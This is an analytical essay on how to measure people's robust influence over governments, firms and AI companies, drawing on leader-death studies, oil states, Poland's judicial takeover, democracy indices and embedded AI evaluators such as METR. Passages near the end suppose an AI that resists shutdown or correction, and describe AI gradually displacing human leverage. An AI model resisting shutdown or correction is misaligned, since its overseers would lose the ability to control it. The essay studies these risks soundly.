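Some successors are better for growth and others worse, so the average change across all the deaths could be zero even if leaders matter a great deal. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed by unusually large amounts in either direction. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, a measure of variation in growth was 31 per cent higher than normal after leaders' deaths.

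A rough calculation shows how large an effect on growth that could imply. Suppose a country's annual growth rate has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The change in average growth from one five-year period to the next would then have a variance of 2 × 36/5, or 14.4, by chance alone. An increase of 31 per cent adds about 4.5. If the effects of successive leaders are independent, each leader accounts for half of that, or about 2.2, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. This matches Jones and Olken's own estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The estimate describes leaders in general and, as *Leader Value Added* points out, reveals little about any particular one.

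Growth changed after the deaths of autocrats, but not detectably after the deaths of democratic leaders. Among autocrats, the effects were largest where no party or legislature could challenge the leader. Such constraints seem to make outcomes depend less on who is in charge, which is the assumption behind Henisz's index of vetoes. Leaders also affected monetary policy substantially, while the evidence on trade and public spending was ambiguous.

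The result for democracies is less certain than the result for autocracies. Only 22 of the deaths were in democracies, so the measured variation could easily be 30 per cent above or below its expected value by chance, which is about as large as the whole effect in the full sample. Jones and Olken also warn that leaders can matter without producing a visible change if their successors resemble them. This is quite likely in a democracy where a deputy from the same party takes over.

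### Why stable outcomes are not enough

If outcomes stay the same when a hostile leader replaces a friendly one, something must be constraining the leaders, but it need not be the public.

| Country | Chance of the policy if the public favours it | Chance if the public opposes it | S(*d*) under either leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlocked country | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Responsive country | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

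In the deadlocked country, army officers or rival party bosses may be blocking the public as well as the leader. A researcher who watched only the change of leader would miss this and rate the two countries as equally well protected. To tell them apart, the researcher has to see what happens when public opinion changes. Data on economic growth cannot show this, because nearly everyone wants growth all the time.

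Outcomes can also change while most responsiveness remains. Suppose a new leader in the responsive country lowers the two probabilities from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.60 and 0.10. The policy becomes less likely whatever people want, so a succession study would show a large leader effect. But S(*d*) falls only from 0.60 to 0.50, so the public keeps most of its influence.

### What the successful reforms had in common

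The clearest gains came from reforms that let people act without the power-holder's agreement and that left the power-holder with something to lose.

| What changed | What people could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral divorce | Leave, remarry and claim a share of the assets | Probably large gains for women, including many who stayed |
| Visa reform in the Emirates | Join another firm after a contract ended | Gains for migrants already there, losses for new ones |
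| Clinic programme, begun in 2004 | Discuss staff performance and agree a plan | Large reported gains in care and health |
| Clinic programme, begun in 2014 | The same | Small gains in care, none in health on average |
| More judicial review | Have a court send a decision back | No clear evidence of improvement |
| Worker seats on German boards | Vote, but lose if shareholders were united | No detectable effect on wages |

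These studies do not show that exit works and contestation does not. Both exit reforms gave people a right that they could use by themselves, while the clinic programmes gave villagers no formal power over staff, and the judicial review study compared numbers of challenges rather than stronger and weaker courts. A fair comparison would need a channel whose reviewer could reverse decisions and penalise those who made them. Such a channel might do better, since the clinic programmes had a stronger effect where government officials attended the meetings, and the Chinese counties replied more often to letters containing a threat.

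The main exception is the first Ugandan experiment, where the reported gains were large even though villagers could not dismiss anyone either. Staff may have feared losing their neighbours' respect, or they may have wanted to do better once they learned how their clinic was performing. If the second explanation is right, the gains depended on goodwill and would not be evidence of robust influence, however long they lasted.

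### Combining the two designs

To measure robust influence directly, a study would have to vary the feature, the power-holder and what people want. None of the researchers discussed here has done this. Jones and Olken come closest, because they compare leaders' deaths in office under stronger and weaker constraints. But countries did not acquire their constitutions at random, and Jones and Olken do not measure what each public wanted.

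German companies would be a good place to test whether workers' influence survives a change of chief executive. The 1994 cut-off assigned worker seats almost at random among companies founded around that time. Researchers could choose a decision on which workforces differ, such as whether to take a pay settlement partly as extra leave, and ask employees every year which they would prefer. They could then compare S(*d*) before and after the sudden death of a chief executive. If worker seats provide robust influence, S(*d*) should fall less in companies with worker seats than in those without, especially when the new executive cares less about the staff than the previous one did.

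The difficulty would be finding enough deaths. With 1,000 companies of each kind and one chief executive in 200 dying each year, there would be 100 deaths in each group after 20 years. If half of each group's workforces wanted the extra leave, S(*d*) under the new executives would have a standard error of up to 0.10 in each group, and the difference between the groups would have a standard error of up to 0.14. Worker seats would have to raise S(*d*) by almost 0.3 for the researchers to be confident that the difference was not due to chance. Including planned retirements would add many cases, but a board that knows its chief executive is leaving has time to choose a successor who suits it.

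## Whether the features last when the powerful need people less

The German reform of 1994 took a right away from workers in many newly founded corporations, and any channel, exit right or veto can also be taken away. A hostile power-holder may start by removing the feature that protects people, so an observer also needs to know what keeps that feature in force. Some theorists credit law and a public willing to defend it. Others think power-holders tolerate these features only while they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.

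### Law or need

In 1997 the political scientist Barry Weingast made a strong case that law can restrain a ruler by helping citizens act together. A ruler who wants to abuse one group can often count on the others to stand by, especially if citizens disagree about what counts as an abuse. A written rule helps them agree. If a constitution requires an election every four years and the ruler cancels one, everyone knows that the ruler has broken the rule and that everyone else knows it too. A ruler who expects citizens to resist together will hold the election. Such resistance is close to Lovett and Pettit's idea of constitutional resistance, and it can protect people the ruler does not particularly need.

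Rulers may accept limits on their power because they need other people's wealth. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder point out that people with movable wealth have leverage over a ruler only while the ruler depends on them. A ruler who needs their investment now but may not in ten years cannot credibly promise to treat them well later, so they may invest elsewhere. The ruler can solve this problem by setting up a parliament that will still be binding in ten years. In seventeenth-century England, wool producers, merchants and financiers held assets that the crown found hard to count and tax, and monarchs who needed money for wars had to become more responsive to them.

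Limits that a ruler accepts out of need may disappear when the need ends. Clark, Golder and Golder cite research showing that democratic reforms in countries receiving foreign aid tend to stop, or even reverse, when the aid is interrupted. They also cite a finding by Dietrich and Wright that aid increases political competition on paper but not in practice.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Need may explain why a ruler creates a parliament, and law may explain why it survives. Investors would not be reassured by a parliament that they expected to vanish once the ruler no longer needed them. The accounts differ on governments that no longer need people while the old rules are still in force.

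### Governments that live on oil

Oil-producing states are the usual test. Political scientists call the association between resource revenue and authoritarian rule the political resource curse. A government that can pay its soldiers and officials from oil revenue has less reason to bargain with taxpayers, and it can use the money to buy off or repress opponents.

Clark, Golder and Golder argue that a government's dependence on this revenue matters, rather than the amount it has. Suppose two governments each earn $10 billion a year from oil, and the first also collects $90 billion in taxes while the second collects $5 billion. If half of each country's tax revenue moved abroad, the first government would lose 45 per cent of its income and the second 17 per cent. They also expect resource revenue to keep dictatorships in place without necessarily undermining democracies. In Canada, Norway,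 Britain and the United States, the money arrived after democratic institutions were well established, so the public could already watch how the government spent it.

The evidence for the curse has changed several times. Michael Ross's 2001 article *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil-reliant countries may differ from others in many other ways. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that greater reliance on oil or minerals did not tend to make a country less democratic.

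Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect began only in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. When governments took control of the industry and its revenue, oil began to hinder transitions to democracy. This timing fits the argument from need, because oil frees a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government receives the money.

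Dependence is harder to study than abundance, however, because bad government can cause dependence. If misrule shrinks a country's non-oil economy from $90 billion to $30 billion while oil stays at $10 billion, oil's share of the economy rises from 10 to 25 per cent. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that oil caused the misrule.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use oil states to warn about governments that may one day live on AI revenue. They write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and give many citizens public jobs and subsidised services. A state that does not need its people's taxes can still treat them well, as a benevolent master can.

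Such generosity may come from fear as well as kindness. When protests spread across the Arab world in early 2011, the Saudi government announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, jobs and benefits. People whose work a ruler doesn't need may still have some influence if they can cause enough trouble.

### How Poland's government took over its courts

A government can also dismantle checks while it still needs its people, as Poland's did. The conservative Law and Justice party won the presidency and a parliamentary majority in 2015, but not the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in three judges whom the outgoing parliament had validly elected to the Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws, and swore in the new majority's choices instead. The government also declined to publish some of the Tribunal's judgments.

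Parliament then gave itself the power to choose most members of the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges. In 2018 it lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age, which would have removed more than a third of the court's judges.

The Polish government depended on people's work and taxes throughout, but few people will emigrate or stop working over who sits on a judicial council. A government's need for its people protects them best from losses that would make them stop cooperating, and a government can remove a check in steps too small to provoke that. Public vigilance briefly achieved more. After large protests in July 2017, President Duda vetoed two of three bills on the courts, but in December he signed revised versions that made many of the same changes.

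The European Union had more success. In October 2018 its Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the early retirements, and parliament soon reinstated the judges. In 2021 the court began fining Poland €1 million a day over a disciplinary chamber for judges, while the European Commission held back billions of euros in funds. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022 but replaced it with another. The EU had a court outside the government's control and money that the government wanted, so this episode gives some support to both accounts.

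Voters removed the government in October 2023, on a turnout of about 74 per cent, and the Commission unblocked the funds the next year. But Duda, who was still president, asked the Tribunal itself to review bills that would rebuild it and the Council, and a candidate backed by Law and Justice succeeded him in 2025. At the end of that year the main repairs to the courts were still not law, and the thousands of appointments made on the altered Council's nomination remained in dispute. The new government, too, had stopped publishing the Tribunal's judgments, on the grounds that the Tribunal was improperly constituted.

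The president's powers thus helped preserve changes that his own side had made. An observer should record how many people a government would need on its side to remove a check, and how many would have to agree to restore it.

### When AI does the work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could reduce the need for people across the economy, culture and the state. They say these institutions keep serving people partly through explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly through implicit alignment, which arises because institutions need human participation to function. A dictator who needs engineers, for example, has a reason to pay for schools and hospitals even if nobody can demand them.

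In Barry's terms, implicit alignment is luck, because the dictator would build the schools whatever people wanted. But this luck is unusually dependable because it does not rely on the dictator's kindness. Kulveit and colleagues expect both explicit control and implicit alignment to weaken as AI replaces human labour and thinking. Losing influence in one area could also weaken it in others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, which also affect the economy. They think people could permanently lose their influence this way, even if no AI system abruptly seizes power.

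Ingham and Lovett's *c*, the amount a government would lose by interfering with a group, helps show where the two accounts disagree about this future. The table divides *c* into four hypothetical parts.

| What the government would lose | Today | AI does most of the work | AI does the policing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and taxes that the group would withhold | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Disruption from protests | 3 | 3 | 1 |
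| Cooperation of officials who object | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Penalties from courts and elections | 4 | 4 | 4 or 0 |
| Total (*c*) | 15 | 10 | 6 or 2 |

Those who trust the law would enter 4 in the last column, because the rules have not changed. Those who emphasise how much the powerful need the group would enter 0, because a court cannot penalise a government unless people with some power over it will enforce the ruling. On either view the group is less safe than today, even though nobody has repealed any of its rights.

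Exit loses its force first. If an AI system takes over most of an engineer's job, she can still leave, but her employer may no longer depend on her enough to give way (*L* > 1). If other firms install the same system, their offers get worse and *E* may fall below zero, in which case leaving no longer protects her either. An observer who checks only whether workers have somewhere to go will notice the worse offers but not the employer's reduced dependence.

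Appeals could stay effective longer if the reviewer can reverse decisions. Large numbers of complaints put pressure on an insurer partly because employees have to answer them, and AI could answer them at very little expense. But an order to pay for a patient's treatment would cost the insurer as much as before. As people's cooperation loses value, an observer should give less weight to a channel that only causes inconvenience or embarrassment.

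A required signature still works as a veto as long as someone enforces the requirement, but automation weakens both strikes and officials' refusals. If an unjust order needs five officials, each with a 0.6 probability of refusing, the chance that at least one will stop it is 99 per cent. If an AI system that never refuses replaces four of them, the chance falls to 60 per cent, and if it replaces all five, to zero. RAND's coalition metrics would measure this change if they covered the people who carry out decisions as well as those who make them.

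### Influence that does not come from working

The most direct reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that many people already have influence without working. Pensioners can vote out a government that cuts their pensions, and shareholders control companies they have never worked for. Neither right depends on the holder's labour, so people could keep both even if their work were no longer needed. But today's pensioners live among workers the state still needs, and many of those workers expect to draw a pension themselves. The pensioners' influence is therefore weak evidence about a country in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

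Ownership might replace some of the leverage that people now get from work. If AI does most of the work, governments will need investment from its owners, who may be able to move it elsewhere. Everyone else will have this leverage only if they own some of the assets too.

Alaska has tried something similar with oil, paying its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and a year later the state's supreme court ruled that the payment depended on the ordinary budget. The next governor won office after promising to pay the dividend in full, but payments have stayed below the old formula. Alaskans had courts, votes and a shared interest in the money, and still could not secure all of it. Shares held in each person's name would probably be harder to cut, because a government would have to take people's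 property rather than pass a smaller budget.

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI use when a provider sells it. A 10 per cent tax would add $0.10 to each dollar a customer spends on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. They want governments to pass such laws while they still have an incentive to. The tax could replace revenue from workers, but it would not by itself make the government need them. Because final consumers would bear the tax, the government would have some reason to keep people able to buy AI services. That reason would be weak if most of people's income came from the government, because the tax would recover only part of what it had paid them.

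The evidence from oil is more hopeful, because established democracies would begin to rely on AI revenue with their institutions already in place, as Norway did with oil. Norway's experience suggests that institutions can outlast a government's need for taxes. However, Norway still needed Norwegians as officials, teachers and police officers. AI could reduce that need as well, and Norway's experience does not show whether institutions would survive that change.

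Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions to AI does not in itself disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An observer can check some of this now, for example by asking whether a hospital that uses an AI system to schedule operations could run for a week without that system.

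### Whether a friendly AI would still be a master

In *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people would lose their freedom to a superintelligent AI even if it remained sympathetic to them. Drawing on Pettit, he reasons that an AI able to interfere in people's choices without regard to their interests would dominate them however kind it was, just as the pets of kind owners are still pets. He concludes that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to do it at all.

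*Digital Domination* applies the same idea of freedom to today's advertising and social media algorithms. In one example, a man secretly shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browsing window because targeted advertisements might otherwise ruin the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has adjusted his behaviour to a power he cannot hold to account. National governments also struggle to hold the companies behind these algorithms to account, because the companies operate in many countries and innovate quickly.

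*Digital Domination* discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's more favourable view of automation. They argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination, because algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and do not get hungry or proud. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, customers must be able to challenge its decisions, or it may simply transmit the will of its creators. Their argument is more convincing for software that applies fixed rules than for a system that plans and chooses its own methods, as Sparrow's superintelligence would.

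A defender of friendly AI could also argue that its goodwill might be more reliable than a person's. If everyone knew that the system could not become hostile, people might have no more reason to guard against it than against the housemate who would never accept prison to hold someone captive. But knowing this would require much better evidence about an AI system's dispositions than anyone has today, and people would still depend on whoever could retrain it.

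Sparrow's argument is weaker if people can shut the system down or replace it, because the system could not interfere with impunity. But the shutdown has to work even when the system resists. If people can correct an AI only because it is willing to be corrected, their influence still depends on its goodwill.

### Moving to another AI provider

Someone who dislikes one AI system may be able to use another but, as with employers, switching doesn't protect them from faults that the alternatives share. If every provider keeps records of its users' conversations, a user who objects gains nothing by switching. Countries also have less choice than the number of products suggests. Irwin and colleagues note that the vast majority of companies making the most advanced models are based in a handful of countries. A foreign government that can choose among several American firms may still be just as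 exposed to decisions made in Washington.

Systems can share faults without agreement between their makers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

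Suppose a lending model wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound applicants, and a sound applicant applies to five banks. If the banks use models whose errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same model and give it the same information, the chance is 1 in 10. The applicant also has no say in which model a bank uses, because the AI company's customer is the bank.

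A user with a good alternative may still have little influence over the provider, which loses almost nothing when one subscriber leaves. Switching also becomes harder once an assistant holds years of someone's files and knows how that person works. A model that people can download and run themselves is a more secure alternative because its maker cannot easily take back existing copies, though users need suitable hardware and may still depend on the maker for improvements. An observer should therefore check whether the alternatives rely on the same underlying model, the same cloud company or the same government's permission.

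### Evaluators whom a company lets in

Most people cannot inspect an AI company, so they must rely on someone who can. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The company therefore lets outsiders examine the information and publish their conclusions.

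EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what belongs in them. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) gives the verbatim reproduction of confidential intellectual property as an example of what can be redacted. METR normally has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. It may say publicly what access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

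春夏冬 does not say who can end the access, but quotes Anthropic as saying that it lets evaluators in voluntarily. In September, before Anthropic announced these terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke at will any authority METR has. None of the reported terms rules this out. Unless the contract provides otherwise, an observer should assume that the access will last only as long as Anthropic is willing to grant it.

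Two METR publications show how little a company's restraint on one occasion reveals about the next.

| Publication | What Anthropic had the right to remove | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a risk report, 20 October | Any part, and it could veto the whole review | Nothing |
| Assessment of AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research, 5 November | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

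The first was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written under earlier terms. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards. Anthropic let this criticism stand, so a reader might have concluded that its right to veto and redact hardly mattered.

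METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out sixteen days later. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it used its right to disclose that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence behind them. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, which was a wider right than the terms announced in October gave it.

The British parliament's business committee asked for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The same day, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

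Under the standards for contestation, METR provides notice, which is valuable because outsiders would otherwise know much less. The reported terms give it no power to reverse a decision, so its influence depends on how customers, governments and the public react to what it publishes. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing its acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

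A company can also deliver a weaker voluntary check than it promised. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of that pledge.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes what they find. A law giving AI evaluators similar powers would make their access depend less on the company's goodwill. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

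## How to combine the features with direct tests

METR can tell the public about a danger at Anthropic, but under the reported terms it cannot make the company act. Most channels of influence likewise work well at some steps and badly at others. To compare them, an observer has to combine several ratings into one, and the rule used to combine them can affect the result more than the ratings themselves.

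### Steps that must all succeed

Suppose 60 per cent of the people whom an agency treats wrongly learn the real reason for its decision, and 30 per cent of those people file a challenge. A tribunal reverses half of the challenged decisions, and the agency carries out 90 per cent of the reversals. The chance that the agency corrects a wrongful decision is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.081, so the channel fails more than nine times in ten. Averaging the four figures gives 0.575, which would wrongly suggest that the channel usually works.

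An extra 0.1 at any step raises an average by the same amount. When the steps are multiplied, raising the filing rate from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the result to 0.108, while raising compliance from 0.9 to 1 increases it only to 0.09. If the agency stopped complying altogether, the product would fall to 0 but the average would still be 0.35. Multiplication gives a better estimate of robust influence because a hostile agency has to break only one step to defeat the channel.

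Each figure must be a share of the people who got past the previous step. If 30 per cent were the share of all wronged people who file, it would already account for the many who never learn the reason, and the observer should leave out the 0.6.

### Features that can replace one another

Someone with several kinds of protection needs only one of them to work. Suppose the agency's decisions also require a signature from a residents' association, which refuses to sign 70 per cent of the wrongful ones. People's protection is then at least 0.7, however bad the tribunal is. Averaging 0.7 with the tribunal's 0.081 would give 0.39, which is too low because a poor tribunal doesn't weaken the veto.

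The true figure could be slightly higher than 0.7, because people can still challenge what the association lets through. If the two protections fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3 × 0.919, or 0.72. But a government that takes over the association may take over the tribunal too, so using the strongest feature alone is safer.

Exit and the power-holder's dependence cannot replace each other, because a complaint in the game of exit and voice succeeds only when both are present. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.9 chance that a nurse could credibly threaten to leave and, independently, a 0.2 chance that the hospital needs her enough to give way. The chance that her threat works is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, whereas averaging the two figures would give 0.55. The observer should still report the 0.9 separately, because it is her chance of escaping a bad employer.

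Contestation and exit are harder to combine, since each can replace the other for one person while weakening it for everyone else. Suppose a rival agency opens, and the quarter of people who can afford to use it leave. If they had filed most of the challenges, and the filing rate among those who remain is only 0.1, the first agency can expect to correct 2.7 per cent of its wrongful decisions instead of 8.1 per cent, so it has less reason to avoid making them. An observer should therefore calculate a separate figure for each group, because the people who left are safer and those who stayed are less safe.

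### How existing indices combine features

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg asks about 4,200 experts to rate specific features of countries' politics, such as whether officials intimidate voters. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) uses V-Dem's data to score how far others have constrained each country's government since 1900.

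| Kind of accountability | Who constrains the government | What goes into the score |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Citizens | Quality of elections, share of people who can vote, whether the chief executive is elected, freedom of parties |
| Horizontal | Courts, legislatures and other state bodies | Independence of courts, compliance with rulings, investigations of the executive, whether the executive respects the constitution |
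| Diagonal | Media and civil society | Press freedom, free expression, freedom of civil society organisations, public engagement in politics |

Lührmann and colleagues combine these items with a statistical model instead of multiplying them. The model treats each item as an imperfect sign of an underlying level of accountability, and gives more weight to items that rise and fall with the others. The *Constraining Governments Online Appendix* reports that the horizontal score correlates at only 0.30 with the existence of a legislature, but at 0.96 with whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice. This is further evidence against simply counting institutions.

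To check validity, Lührmann and colleagues asked whether the items matched their definition of accountability, whether the scores agreed with similar indices, and whether they predicted the outcomes expected from theory. The overall score correlated at 0.92 with a World Bank index, and countries with higher scores had lower infant mortality. But these checks cannot separate robust influence from goodwill, because a kind ruler who left judges alone and paid for good clinics could pass all three.

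One item in the horizontal score measures goodwill fairly directly. It records whether the executive respects the constitution, which Lührmann and colleagues describe as executive self-restraint. An observer estimating robust influence should leave this item out. V-Dem's questions about courts are more useful because they measure how often the government complies with rulings it disagrees with.

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, scores 174 countries on representation, rights, the rule of law and participation. *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2025) describes how it produces these scores from 154 indicators in 22 outside data sets. The organisation deliberately gives no overall score for democracy. When choosing how to combine scores, it considers whether a low score on one part should drag down the rest and whether a high score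 on another part can compensate.

International IDEA scores representation by multiplying a score for competitive elections by a score for the right to vote, because representative government needs both. A country whose parties compete freely (0.9) for the votes of a small elite (0.1) gets 0.09, where averaging would give it 0.5. International IDEA scores the rule of law with factor analysis, which extracts what several measures have in common. The parts of that score, which include judicial independence and freedom from corruption, are so closely correlated that how they are combined usually matters less.

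This is reasonable for describing most countries, but less safe for estimating what a hostile government could do. Such a government can break one step and leave the rest intact, as Poland's did when it declined to publish some of the Constitutional Tribunal's judgments. Measures that are normally correlated then predict one another poorly.

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index averages two versions, one that multiplies five components and one that adds them. If a country scored 0.9 on four components and 0.1 on the fifth, the product would be 0.07 and the simple average 0.74. The country would still score about 0.40, the midpoint, despite doing very badly on one component.

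### Counting events or asking experts

Experts' ratings are useful only if the experts' standards stay the same. V-Dem and Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedoms, have both reported a global decline in democracy. In 2023 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at facts that need little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found no comparable decline. They suggested that gloomy news might have made the experts harsher while the countries they rated stayed the same.

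Knutsen and colleagues, who include leaders of V-Dem, replied that today's elected leaders tend to undermine democracy by pressuring judges, journalists and civil society, which election results may not show. They also criticised Little and Meng for combining facts in a simple average, in which a missing term limit counts as much as having no voters. And they questioned how objective the facts were. In one of the election data sets Little and Meng used, two coders looking at the same case agreed 83 per cent of the time on average.

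Knutsen and colleagues argue that if experts' general pessimism were lowering the ratings, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, scores fell significantly in 32 countries, rose in 11, and did not change significantly in more than 100. Fewer than 1.4 per cent of experts had changed an earlier rating, and those who did were not consistently more pessimistic. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, which surveyed experts on American democracy, found that those who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the rest.

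Little and Meng replied in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that none of these tests directly examined the bias they had proposed, and that nobody had disputed their figures on elections. They asked why, if leaders had weakened people's rights, those leaders were not staying in power longer. Treisman, in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, agreed that the problem is much smaller than many people think. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* also describes earlier claims of global decline as overstated.

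Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, tried to settle the matter by building a computer model to predict the indices from 26 observable facts, such as parties' vote shares. They trained it only on data from before 2000, when experts had little reason to expect a decline, then used it to predict the scores for later years.

| Global average, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Highest since 2001 | 2022 | Fall |
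|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's index | 0.531 (2012) | 0.494 | 0.037 |
| V-Dem's index, predicted from facts | 0.553 (2017) | 0.542 | 0.011 |
| Freedom House's index | 0.586 (2005) | 0.526 | 0.060 |
| Freedom House's index, predicted from facts | 0.652 (2017) | 0.641 | 0.011 |

The predicted declines start later and are much smaller. Weitzel and colleagues conclude that the average level of democracy has declined modestly at most. But their method assumes that the same facts indicate the same level of democracy as they did before 2000. If rulers have since learned to weaken their opponents while keeping elections respectable, the model will overestimate democracy.

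The most direct test of the experts is *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88 per cent of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. A random half answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), their average rating was 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the other half, a difference that could be due to chance. The same question lowered ratings of the trend in local restaurants from 0.71 to 0.63, a statistically significant difference.

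Marquardt and colleagues interpret this as a sign that experts can keep world news out of judgements on their own subject. The experiment is reassuring but not conclusive, because the data are consistent with a fall of up to 0.11 in democracy ratings, which would be larger than the effect on restaurants. The question also merely reminded experts of a belief they already held, so the experiment cannot show how they would have rated their countries without that belief.

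The dispute supports measuring influence with both kinds of evidence, applied to narrow questions. A count of ruling parties that lost and left office shows that voters could remove them, but not whether a judge could stop them. An expert who knows the courts can assess that, and is less likely to be swayed by the general mood if asked about a particular kind of ruling. When a rating changes, checking whether the same experts gave the old and new scores is also useful. International IDEA warns that some V-Dem scores since 2013 may have moved because experts left the project.

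Little and Meng warn that autocracies with parties, legislatures and courts tend to last longer than those without, partly because rulers use these bodies to buy off or monitor opponents. Lührmann and colleagues assume that even the worst elections make a government more accountable than having no elections would. That assumption is wrong if elections mainly help a ruler find out which districts to punish.

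### Reading features and responsiveness together

The strength of people's protections and the measured responsiveness of the power-holder should be reported as separate scores. A housing board with responsiveness of 0.8 and protections rated 0.1 has the same average, 0.45, as one with responsiveness of 0.1 and protections rated 0.8. But the first board probably has a kind chair, while the second may have an appeals panel that nobody uses.

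| | High measured responsiveness | Low measured responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong features** | Probably robust influence. Check what the power-holder did after rulings it disliked. | The features may be unused, for show, or in other people's hands. Follow cases step by step and find out who holds each veto. |
| **Weak features** | Probably goodwill, or pressure that the observer missed. Compare requests with and without a threat, or watch what happens under a successor. | Probably little influence, though people may be lucky. Look for a time when their wishes changed or they organised. |

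Cases with strong features but low responsiveness are the hardest to interpret. People may be using a veto to keep an arrangement that already suits them, which a study that looks for improvements would miss. The vetoes may also belong to generals or party bosses, as in the deadlocked country. If neither explanation fits, the observer should find out where challenges fail and review some decisions that nobody challenged.

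Where features are weak and responsiveness is high, the observer should consider what the power-holder might fear. The Chinese counties answered more letters when the writer hinted at collective action, though the writer had no court to turn to. If threats make no difference and the power-holder would lose nothing by refusing, goodwill is the likely explanation.

The features help distinguish organisations that have to respond to people's wishes from those that want to. Suppose 100 organisations respond well, 40 because they have to and 60 because they want to, and that 32 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 have strong features. An organisation with strong features then has a 64 per cent chance of being one that has to respond (32 out of 50), and an organisation with weak features has a 16 per cent chance (8 out of 50).

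Testing whether an organisation obeys a ruling it strongly dislikes can narrow this down further. Suppose 90 per cent of the organisations that have to respond would obey, compared with 40 per cent of those that respond out of goodwill. Of the 50 organisations with strong features, about 29 of the 32 that have to respond would pass, along with about 7 of the 18 that respond out of goodwill, which would be obeying by choice. An organisation that passed would therefore have an 80 per cent chance of being unable to ignore people.

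### When a feature becomes a target

These figures hold only while nobody rewards organisations for having the features. If a funder started paying for appeals panels, all 100 organisations might set one up. The chance that an organisation with a panel has to respond would then be 40 per cent, the same as before the observer looked for panels.

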